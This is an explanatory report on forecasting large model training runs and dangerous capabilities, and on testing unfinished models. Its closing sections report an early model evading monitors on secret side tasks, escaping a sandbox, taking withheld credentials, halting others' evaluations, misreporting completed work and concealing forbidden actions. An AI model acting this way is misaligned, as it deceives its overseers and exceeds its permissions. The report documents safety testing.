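A developer also has to choose settings such as the learning rate, and the values that work best for a small model can make training fail on a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tuned a translation model and copied its settings to one four times as wide, and training diverged when they used the usual method.

A layer's width is the number of values it works with, and each of its outputs is a sum over all its inputs. The parameters are random at the start of training, so the terms in this sum partly cancel. A sum of 256 terms is typically about 16 times the size of one term, and a sum of 4,096 terms about 64 times. But a training step moves the parameters in a coordinated way, so the terms it adds tend to have the same sign, and their sum can be 256 times the size of one term in the narrower layer and 4,096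 times in the wider one. The same learning rate therefore has a much larger effect in the wider layer.

Yang, Hu and colleagues used a method called maximal update parametrization, which adjusts the starting values and learning rate of each type of layer according to its width. With the Adam optimizer, making the model 16 times as wide cuts the learning rate of its middle layers to a sixteenth but leaves the rate of the input layer unchanged. The input layer, which reads in the words, doesn't need a lower rate and would hardly learn with one. The developer finds the best base learning rate on a small model and uses it for the large one.

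"Tensor Programs V" tested whether settings tuned on a small model would work on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The search used a model with about 40 million parameters, a sixteenth as wide, and took 7 percent as much compute as pretraining the large model. A single full-length trial at the larger size would have taken as much compute as the pretraining run itself. The large model trained with these settings outperformed the original GPT-3 of the same size and was comparable to one twice as large. Part of that gain may have come from the new model's different form of attention and more precise arithmetic.

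To choose settings for BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million parameters, the team tried 256 combinations on a small model. All 256 trials together took about as much compute as training BERT-large once.

Some settings don't carry over from a small model to a large one. The best settings for dropout and weight decay, which keep a model from memorising its training data, depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. The best size for the weights' starting values also changed with the number of layers. The small model also can't be too small. In the team's language-model tests, settings generally transferred from models at least 256 wide and four layers deep that had trained for at least 5,000 steps.

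Transferring settings properly between model sizes also makes ablations fairer, since a new ingredient can look bad only because its settings were wrong for the model's size. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), newer optimizers such as Muon consistently train models 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as a common version of Adam if researchers carry over the settings properly.

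### GPT-4's forecast of its own loss

The best-known forecast for a frontier model is from 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that the company couldn't do extensive tuning at GPT-4's full size, so it developed methods that behaved predictably across sizes. It then trained small models in the same way and fitted a simpler scaling law:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

C is the training compute, c is the floor, and b is negative, so the loss falls as compute grows. The largest of the small models used about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* reads the points off OpenAI's chart and finds that the smallest used about a ten-billionth.

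OpenAI forecast the large run's final loss shortly after the run began, without using any of its results, and the actual loss came out very close to the forecast. The loss was measured on the company's own code, which wasn't in the training data. OpenAI also forecast scores on some programming problems, which is harder than forecasting loss.

OpenAI's successful forecast is good evidence that a carefully controlled training recipe can scale predictably over a factor of 10,000. It doesn't show how often such forecasts succeed, because OpenAI reported only one and had little reason to publish a failure. OpenAI also left out the fitted constants and the model's size, so outsiders can't repeat the forecast.

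### Forecasting reinforcement learning

GPT-4's forecast covered pretraining, but developers have since moved a lot of compute into RL. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. RL needs a different formula because researchers measure its progress by the share of tasks solved, which can't exceed 100 percent. The one they chose rises slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off:

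pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^steepness)

The midpoint is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. Suppose a model starts at a pass rate of 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.61, a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 2. The formula then predicts a pass rate of 0.55 after 8,000 GPU-hours and 0.59 after 16,000.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study which choices affect a model's performance ceiling and which only affect how quickly the model approaches it. They first tested changes on an 8-billion-parameter model for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Then they ran the combined recipe and its variants for 16,000 GPU-hours each, fitting a curve to the first half of each run and checking it against the second. Finally, they ran the recipe for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted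 the rest.

These forecasts extrapolate much less far than GPT-4's. They usually predict the second half of a run from the first, so the developer has to complete half the run before it gets a forecast. The longest extrapolation in the study, on Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout model, went from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. The curves also worked best for stable recipes, which a developer can't always identify in advance.

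Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on a wider range of tasks. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics, which the model was being trained on, but much less so for coding and planning.

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) fitted a law to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the loss at the end of pretraining predicted chess performance after RL. If that also held for general models, developers could forecast part of RL's result before starting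 it. But a chess program can check every move exactly, which is impossible for most of what a language model does.

The longest extrapolations come from small game-playing models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions for runs with up to 100 times the compute in two video-game environments. Predictions worked much better for Elo scores, which rate players by their results against each other, than for average game scores. So the choice of measure may sometimes explain a poor forecast.

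### Where extrapolation breaks

A fitted curve describes one recipe, and changing the data can change the curve. Cheng and colleagues ran RL once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted two curves to each run, one that levels off and one that keeps rising. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, so the researchers could not have known from the early results which to trust. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the rising curve, while the mixed run levelled off.

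The choice of training data can also affect pretraining scaling laws. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar exponents for general web text and program code, but Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work in which better data lowered the optimal number of tokens per parameter.

Small experiments can also mislead because of how researchers set them up. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. They attribute part of the difference to the learning rate, which normally falls towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had planned every run for the same large number of tokens, so its results for smaller amounts of data came from models whose learning rate was still high, which made short training look worse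 than it was. Many of the team's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that very small models give different projections from larger ones. Several developers followed the 2020 advice, and by Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis, Gopher was about four times too large for its compute.

Other problems appear only in large or long runs. Yang, Hu and colleagues successfully carried their settings over to the 6.7-billion-parameter model, but its training still diverged often because of numerical errors, so they had to switch from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic. Khatri and colleagues kept their first RL tests short because some choices became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours. A developer who tested only up to that point could adopt a setting that fails in the full run.

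The ranking of two recipes can also reverse during training, so a team that picks the early leader can end up with the worse option for a long run. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, small batches looked better early in RL, but larger batches overtook them. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but improved the final result. Tan and colleagues found that, for the same compute, a 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of a 72-billion-parameter one at first, but the larger model later overtook it.

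Small RL experiments can still be useful when the recipe that leads early falls behind later. Khatri and colleagues identified some recipes that started slowly as better in the long run by comparing the ceilings of their fitted curves instead of their current scores. But this method only works if each run is long enough to show where the curve is bending.

Some safeguards look unnecessary in small models but help larger ones. More precise arithmetic in the last layer made little difference to the combined RL recipe at 8 billion parameters, but it clearly helped Llama 4 Scout. A developer who kept only the components with a measurable benefit at the smaller size would have dropped the higher-precision arithmetic.

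### How many large trial runs a developer needs

Forecasting the final run takes relatively little compute when the pretraining recipe is familiar. A hundred runs that each use a ten-thousandth of the final run's compute add 1 percent to the total for that run. A series of smaller models leading up to the final one, each using a tenth of the compute of the next, adds only about 11 percent. In the Olmo 3 project, development took several times as much compute as the final runs, so most of the development compute must have gone to other work, such as comparing many recipes.

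Developers use large trial runs to find problems they can't detect with small models, such as numerical errors and instability late in training. The evidence suggests that a developer needs at least one large trial run whenever it substantially changes its model's design, data or arithmetic, and perhaps none if it mostly repeats an earlier recipe. No leading company has published how many of these runs it does.

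A released model can also serve as a trial for a larger one. After giving up on Behemoth, Meta developed a new recipe and fitted a scaling law to a series of small models. Meta reports that the new recipe matches the capabilities of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. It then released Muse Spark, which it describes as small by design. According to Fortune (2026), Meta used Muse Spark to validate the architecture and training method before moving to larger models. The compute for such a model counts as final training compute, although the run also serves as a derisking run.

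RL probably needs more large trials relative to its size. If a developer must run each recipe halfway before it can forecast the result, comparing four recipes uses as much compute as two complete runs. Like other post-training experiments, these trials can produce models worth testing for dangerous capabilities.

A derisking run with a tenth of the final compute may be the closest available preview of a large pretraining run. For a model like Chinchilla, the re-estimated scaling formula predicts a loss of about 2.05 for the preview and 1.97 for the final model. A safety researcher could test the preview for dangerous capabilities, but the difference in loss doesn't show which skills the preview still lacks.

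## Whether small models reveal what large ones can do

Developers can often predict the loss of a large run before it starts, but the loss alone doesn't show whether the model could break into a server or help design a virus. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and such skills depend on a small part of that text and on making many correct decisions in a row. Developers have predicted some test scores well from much smaller models, but the best predictions were for harmless tasks, often ones the smaller models could already do some of the time.

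### From loss to test score

Only a few steps lie between compute and score on multiple-choice tests, so they show where the uncertainty comes in. More compute lowers the average loss by an amount a scaling law predicts. The lower average then has to translate into a lower loss on the right answer to a particular question. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models of different sizes with equal loss have similar abilities on a wide variety of tasks, as long as the mix of pretraining data stays the same. On some tasks, though, the relationship between loss and score is erratic, and a lower loss can even come with a worse score. The long-document scores in *Cracks in the Foundation* show that models with equal loss can also differ in ability after a later training stage.

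The loss on an answer converts exactly into a probability:

probability of the right answer = e^(−loss on that answer)

A loss of 4.6 on the right answer means the model gave it a probability of 1 percent, and a loss of 2.3 means 10 percent. But the testing software gives a point only if the right answer is more probable than every other option. If a small model gives the right answer a probability of 1 percent and each of three wrong answers 0.4 percent, it gets the point. A larger model that gives the right answer 2 percent but one wrong answer 3 percent gets no point, even though its loss on the right answer is lower.

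In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much each step in scoring a model's answers weakens the link between its results and its training compute. They tested five families of models and calculated the correlation separately for each question. On ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the log of the right answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. After they took the wrong options into account, this was true of only 40 percent. Marking each answer simply right or wrong weakened the link further.

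Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast from small models because the probability of the wrong options varies by several orders of magnitude, even among cases where the right answer is equally probable. This variation doesn't average out over a whole test, because a shift in probability from one wrong option to another affects the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. A reliable forecast would need a separate trend for every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found hints that such trends exist but did not show that anyone could extrapolate them.

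### A ten-step task

Tasks with many steps also make it harder to judge from small models what large ones can do. If a model has to get all ten steps of a task right, and each step succeeds or fails independently, its chance of completing the task is its success rate per step raised to the tenth power.

| Success rate per step | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
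| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

The first improvement, from 0.5 to 0.8, raises the completion rate by 11 percentage points. The second, from 0.8 to 0.95, is half as large but raises it by 49 points. Someone who counted only completed tasks would see almost no progress and then a large jump.

The weakest of these models succeeds in about one attempt in a thousand, so a test of 100 attempts would show no successes nine times out of ten. A tester would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing one success. Scoring the individual steps would show the model's progress with far fewer attempts.

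Even a good estimate of the success rate per step gives only a rough forecast. If the rate is 0.93 instead of 0.95, the model completes 48 percent of ten-step tasks instead of 60 percent. Longer tasks magnify such errors. With a hundred steps, a rate of 0.95 gives a completion rate of 0.6 percent, and a rate of 0.99 gives 37 percent. The formula also assumes that steps are independent, which isn't true of real tasks. An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again will do better than it predicts, and one that always fails at a particular step will never finish.

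### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which a skill seemed to appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much compute.

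A small model's failure can mislead researchers about what a larger one can do. For example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with the same general design and about eight times the compute.

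Wei and colleagues considered whether the scoring method could be hiding steady progress. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the answers improved among small models even while their scores stayed near chance. They thought the scoring method explained only part of the jumps in scores, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a model to get a long answer entirely right. The improving loss also didn't show at what size the scores would start to rise.

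Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo published the main reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, in 2023. They pointed out that marking a multiple-choice answer right or wrong is also an all-or-nothing rule, and that such rules can make smooth improvement look like a jump. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic answers as entirely right or wrong, ability appeared suddenly as models grew, but when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers, it improved steadily. With enough extra test questions, even the smallest model beat chance under the strict rule. They also made an image classifier's smooth improvement look like a jump by requiring it to classify several images correctly at once.

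Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also found that over 92 percent of the claimed cases of emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, occurred under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice marking. This is weaker evidence than their experiments, because the percentage depends partly on how many of the tests use those two rules. They claimed only that some of the reported abilities were products of the analysis, not that emergent abilities are impossible.

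Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, still saw them on two standard benchmarks when they scored models by the probability of the right answer. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a similar finding by Du and colleagues, who concluded that abilities appear once pretraining loss falls to a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains under continuous measures. In the 2024 study of wrong options, a graded measure called the Brier score also did not restore the link with compute.

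Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks abrupt on one measure and gradual on a finer one. The finer measure is useful for safety because it can show competence building up before a model completes any task. But an attacker needs an exploit that works, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that corresponds to harm. To forecast that score, a developer has to know how the finer measure converts into it, and neither side supplied a method for that.

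### Forecasts of test scores

OpenAI forecast part of GPT-4's performance on the HumanEval programming test from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It fitted this formula:

−(average log of the pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

C is the training compute, and α and k are positive constants fitted to the small models. If those models typically pass 10 percent of the time, the left side is 2.3. If k were 0.1, for example, a thousand times the compute would halve the left side to 1.15, which means a typical pass rate of 32 percent.

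OpenAI registered its forecast for GPT-4 before training finished, using only information from before training began. It sorted the problems into six groups by how hard they were for smaller models. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Its method requires every model in the fit to solve each problem at least once in a large number of attempts, so it can't predict performance on problems that the small models never solve. A new dangerous skill would probably be one that small models never show. OpenAI also reported that on a test called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models got worse as they grew but GPT-4 did well, which is the opposite of what extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted.

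*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a longer extrapolation, which Meta made for the ARC Challenge benchmark. Meta first related compute to the loss on the right answers, using models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP, and then fitted an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into a score. The 405-billion-parameter model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of these models, and the forecast was only slightly too low. However, the forecast didn't come from the small models alone, because the curve also relied on the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute. Meta showed the result for only one benchmark.

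Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that results on many individual questions in that same benchmark tracked compute poorly. At least in this case, the total score was evidently easier to forecast than the answer to any one question. The total score would have less of this advantage in a dangerous-capability test with only a few dozen tasks.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analyzed the benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families instead of training new models. They found that three underlying abilities accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in scores, and the first, a kind of general ability, for nearly 80 percent. Within each family, general ability rose linearly with the log of compute, though families differed in how much ability they gained from a given amount of compute.

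Ruan and colleagues then used these abilities to predict harder skills. From models weaker than GPT-3.5, they derived a formula that accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks through a series of actions. But the formula needs GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests, so it can only estimate results on more demanding tests once a model exists. Those estimates could help a developer decide which snapshots need a full safety test.

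Successful forecasts like these are not typical. A 2025 review by Lourie, Hu and Cho, cited in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), found that many attempts to fit scaling laws to test scores fail. Success depends heavily on the conditions. In controlled settings, Krajewski and colleagues found that scores often followed simple power laws, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026).

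The three researchers who wrote the review were also on a team that has since tried a more flexible method. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that no single formula can work, because some scores rise steadily with scale, some level off and some get worse. They trained a neural network on the histories of public models and used it to extend the curve for a new one. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on tasks and model families absent from its training data. This is a clear improvement for ordinary benchmarks, but a safety team cares about particular tasks, and an average over 66 tasks can hide a large error on one of them.

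### Forecasting a skill before it appears

Snell and colleagues worked on a harder problem, in which all the available models perform at chance. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which can bring out a skill in a model that fails when it only sees a few worked examples in its prompt. The more examples they used for fine-tuning, the weaker the model could be and still show the skill. They described the score with a line that stays flat until the loss falls below a threshold:

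score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

Here E is the loss at which the skill appears, B is the score before that point and A is how steeply it rises afterwards. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues estimate the constants k, α and C by fitting the results of many fine-tuning runs. To forecast when a model will show the skill without fine-tuning, they set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

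The researchers tested the method on four benchmarks with the open OpenLLaMA models. They fitted the formula to snapshots of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which acquired the skills during training. All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the true loss threshold. That tolerance is generous, since the re-estimated Chinchilla formula gives a difference in loss of only about 0.06 between a 3- and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. Many of the forecasts were much closer, however.

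The team then removed the best snapshots to see how early the method would have worked. It could predict ahead by a factor of 4.3 in compute on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 3.9 on the mathematics test GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, CoLA and CommonsenseQA, the factors were 2.3 and 1.9. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 covered a factor of 1,000, but OpenAI had small models that already succeeded some of the time.

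The researchers also applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved only 0.16 percent. The method predicted that the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger model trained on the same data to test this prediction.

### Forecasting dangerous skills

None of these forecasts was about a dangerous skill. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to forecast harmful uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model's help than without it. Experiments that measure uplift can take months, so the paper suggests estimating a new model's uplift as a weighted sum of its public benchmark scores, with weights based on experiments with older models. Biological and cyber risks could need different benchmarks.

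The proposal is untested, and data would be scarce. With only five completed experiments, a researcher could weight very few benchmarks before the formula fitted the old results perfectly by chance. The formula would also fail to detect when a new model helps people in a way its predecessors could not.

Measuring dangerous skills is difficult even in finished models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the science of evaluating capabilities as "not fully mature" and notes that some developers could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their own models. Testers can't check an earlier forecast about a skill if they can't determine whether the finished model has it.

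### Skills that weak elicitation hides

A low score can mean that the tester failed to bring out what the model can do. Snell and colleagues found that the same snapshot could perform at chance when prompted and well above chance after fine-tuning. They don't know whether fine-tuning uncovered a skill the model already had or helped the model learn it. The distinction matters little if an attacker could also fine-tune the model.

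Better tools can make a model much more likely to complete a task without any change to the model itself. If a program that checks the model's work raises its success rate from 0.8 to 0.95 per step, its chance of completing a ten-step task rises from 11 to 60 percent. Repeated attempts also help. A model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in a thousand tries. This is a concern in hacking, where an attacker can often see whether an attempt worked and quickly try again, but it matters less in biology, where each attempt may take weeks of laboratory work.

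The best way to elicit a skill can also change with a model's size. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning helped only models trained with more than about 10^23 FLOP. They also report that fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse but helped much larger ones. A tester who drops a technique because it doesn't work on a small model could therefore underestimate the large one. Ruan and colleagues, however, report that they could predict the gains from written-out reasoning using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

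Some developers promise thorough elicitation when they test what their models can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to fine-tune its models, optimise prompts, connect tools and try groups of cooperating agents, with resources like those an attacker might have. The review gave this part of the framework 75 percent and recommended adding specifics, such as how much compute the company would use for fine-tuning. Repeating these steps for every small model or snapshot would be expensive, so the early tests are likely to get the weakest elicitation.

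*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 document, states that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after deployment. It calls for inexpensive ways to detect abilities that are hard to bring out in a laboratory because they are rare or suppressed.

### How much warning to expect

The case for early warning rests partly on abilities being closely linked. If one general factor explains most of the differences between models, a model is unlikely to become an expert hacker while remaining poor at programming, so ordinary benchmarks should show when a dangerous skill is getting close. Finer scoring, allowing many attempts and fine-tuning can all reveal a skill before a standard test does. A safety team mainly needs to know that a skill is close enough to justify stronger security and more thorough tests, so a forecast can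 be useful even if it is wrong by a factor of two in compute.

Snell and colleagues found that models of different sizes behave alike at the same pretraining loss, even after fine-tuning. A developer can therefore use an early snapshot of the large model, which it has to save anyway, instead of training a separate small one.

One argument against relying on small models is that the developer must choose a skill and build a test for it in advance. Fine-tuning also requires training examples, often a few hundred, and a collection of worked examples of a dangerous task is a hazard. Most of the successful forecasts assumed a fixed recipe, whereas developers change the data during mid-training and then add RL. Mid-training often adds mathematics and code, the material most relevant to cyber skills, so loss may no longer predict ability in an area where a safety team needs forecasts. A lead of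 two to four times in compute is also small compared with the tenfold increase in RL compute that OpenAI reportedly made between o1 and o3. A reassuring forecast could do harm if it led a developer to postpone tests of the real model.

These objections apply much more to negative results than to positive ones. If a small model can already do something dangerous, a larger one trained the same way almost certainly can too, except on the occasional task where models get worse with size. If the small model fails, the larger one may still succeed, so the failure is poor evidence that a large model is safe.

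How early testers can detect a dangerous skill depends on the skill. Specialist knowledge, such as the biology behind a dangerous virus, should be among the easiest to track, because testers know the right answers and can measure their probability even in a weak model. Short cyber tasks, such as exploiting a known type of software flaw, are also good candidates because a computer can check thousands of attempts. A complete intrusion into a company's network is harder to predict. Testers can score each stage separately, but errors compound over many steps, and small models may lack the ability to recover from mistakes. Tests of manipulation have no answer key and require experiments with people. Skills that RL creates after pretraining, and skills that nobody has thought to test, are the least likely to show up early.

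For a skill that does develop during pretraining, the compute factors translate roughly into time, because a model of fixed size trained at a constant speed uses a quarter of its compute in a quarter of the run. In a 100-day run, a skill due to appear on the last day would be predictable on about day 26 with GSM8K's factor of 3.9, and on about day 53 with CommonsenseQA's factor of 1.9. That would leave seven to eleven weeks to prepare, provided that someone was fine-tuning and testing snapshots throughout the run.

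## What developers find when they test unfinished models

Once a large run is under way, a developer can test snapshots of the model itself instead of guessing from smaller models. Some developers describe the results in a system card, a document they publish with a major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that this kind of testing found the model's dangerous hacking skills before release but missed some of its most reckless behaviour, which Anthropic discovered only after staff had started using the model.

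### How staged testing works

Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training. It bases its final judgement of the risk on the versions it might release and on the trend across snapshots, which can show that a skill is developing before any snapshot fully has it.

Many of the tests need a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse. A finished model should refuse to help with a weapon, so asking it for help would mostly measure how well it refuses. Anthropic therefore also tests a "helpful-only" version, which lacks that training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 met 67 percent of the success criteria for a voter suppression campaign in a simulated social media environment. Fully trained versions refused almost from the first message.

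For each automated test of chemical and biological risk, Anthropic reports the highest score from any snapshot of Mythos Preview as an estimate of the most the model can do. This method is cautious because chance alone can make the highest score overstate the model's ability. If six equally able snapshots, each expected to score 50 percent, took a 50-question test, the highest score would typically be about 59 percent.

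Even the highest score from any snapshot can underestimate a model's ability if every snapshot was tested under the same limits. When outside partners tested an early snapshot of Mythos Preview on hacking tasks, its performance was still rising when it reached its token limit, so the results were a lower bound on its ability.

Tests with people take much longer than automated ones. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what they receive. Uplift trials also need graders to judge what people produce with the model's help. Anthropic could not repeat these tests for every snapshot, so it ran them on a helpful-only version from an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview. It chose that snapshot using automated scores and staff knowledge of how the snapshots differed. Based on the scores, it was also confident that the earlier snapshot was about as capable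 as the released model in the areas that mattered.

Automated scores can support that conclusion only if the tests are hard enough to show differences between snapshots. Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of Anthropic's objectively scored tests. In one set of 35 hacking challenges, for example, it solved every challenge on all ten attempts. Two snapshots with perfect scores could still differ on the open-ended work that human trials measure.

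Anthropic checked less for its next model of this class, which it released to vetted partners as Mythos 5 and, with extra safeguards, to the public as Fable 5. It did not directly compare the helpful-only version used in its human trials with the final model, but expected their abilities to be similar. It also found it much harder than before to judge whether the model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of biological weapon. Some of the evidence on that question did come from the final model, including the exercise that gave the strongest warning sign, in which six biologists worked with AI specialists on a plant disease problem.

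| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on known biological weapons | Several snapshots, including helpful-only | Earlier helpful-only version |
| Automated tests on new biological weapons | Several snapshots, including helpful-only | Final model |
| Expert red-teaming and uplift trials | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | Earlier helpful-only version |
| Evidence that the earlier version was representative | Similar scores on automated tests | No direct comparison |
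| Staff use before release | 42 days, from February 24, 2026 | Extensive |
| Release | April 7, 2026, to selected partners | June 9, 2026, to the public as Fable 5 |

Mythos 5 came out 63 days after Mythos Preview, Mythos 5.1 came out 84 days after that, and Mythos 5.2 came out another 69 days later. If staff used each of these three models for 42 days before release, as they did Mythos Preview, internal use would have taken up between half and two thirds of the time between releases. A company on that schedule has to train its next model while it is still learning how the current one behaves.

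Developers can save time by relying on an earlier assessment of a more capable model. If that model could not dramatically speed up AI research, a weaker one presumably can't either. Anthropic used this reasoning for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly notes that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5. But a model that is weaker overall can be stronger at a particular task. With refusals removed, Opus 4.8 met 73 percent of the criteria in the voter suppression test, compared with 60 percent for Mythos Preview.

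### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be far more capable than Anthropic's previous models. Anthropic had previously let staff use a snapshot as soon as tests during training indicated it was ready. Staff could run it in coding agents, which carry out commands on company systems, sometimes without a person approving each step. Anthropic worried that a misaligned model could do damage through these agents, so for the first time it kept a model out of them for a 24-hour review.

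Only a small group had access during the review. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) ran about a dozen checks at the same time. These included:

- A large automated audit, in which another AI model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour. The team repeated it while suppressing the internal signals that appear when the model recognises a test.
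- Tests of whether the model could get around safeguards, and whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous skills.
- Measurements of how much reasoning the model could do without writing it down.
- A replay of a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents.
- A review of the model's recent behaviour in RL.
- Attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own parameters or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

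The team found no evidence that the snapshot had consistent goals of its own that conflicted with what its developers wanted. It refused to steal the parameters or keys, even under pressure. In one case, it received malicious instructions and told the user about them instead of following them.

Some results were less reassuring. The snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes its plans harder for staff to check. It sometimes claimed to have completed steps it hadn't, or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. The team recommended going ahead, the research leadership agreed, and staff began using the model on February 24.

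### What staff discovered

A few dozen significant incidents followed during internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. Anthropic describes several kinds of incident from this period and from its own tests:

- **Doing more than a test asked for.** A simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and notify a researcher. It did both, then published details of the escape on obscure public websites, which nobody had asked for. The computer was separate from the system that held the model's parameters, so the model had not shown that it could copy itself.
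- **Taking access it did not have.** The model obtained credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging and for storing code.
- **Exposing internal material.** It published technical work that the user had wanted to keep private.
- **Damaging other people's work.** A researcher asked it to stop one evaluation. It stopped all similar evaluations, including those of other users, despite warnings to be careful.
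- **Hiding violations.** In rare cases, the model took actions that it appeared to recognise as forbidden, then concealed them. After getting an exact answer in a way the instructions prohibited, it took care not to submit a suspiciously accurate one.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model took these actions to finish its assigned tasks and not to pursue a hidden goal. But the company admits that when it first gave staff these versions, it did not know how risky they were. It had also shared early versions with some outside pilot users, who reported no serious incidents of this kind. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate assessment of Mythos Preview, puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

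The rates that Anthropic reports are small.

| Behaviour | Where it occurred | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining extra access after being blocked | RL training | About 1 in 500 episodes |
| Trying to get around network restrictions | RL training | About 1 in 2,000 episodes |
| Succeeding in getting around them | RL training | About 1 in 10,000 episodes |
| Trying to bypass restrictions | Internal use | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 outputs |
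| Clear dishonesty | Internal use | Fewer than 1 in 500,000 outputs |
| Unauthorised transfer of data | Internal use | Fewer than 1 in 500,000 outputs |

The rates for training and for internal use are not directly comparable, because one training episode can contain many outputs. The low rates in the last two rows could still mean that cases occur regularly. If a company's staff generated 10 million outputs, a rate of 1 in 500,000 would produce 20 incidents.

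### Why the tests missed it

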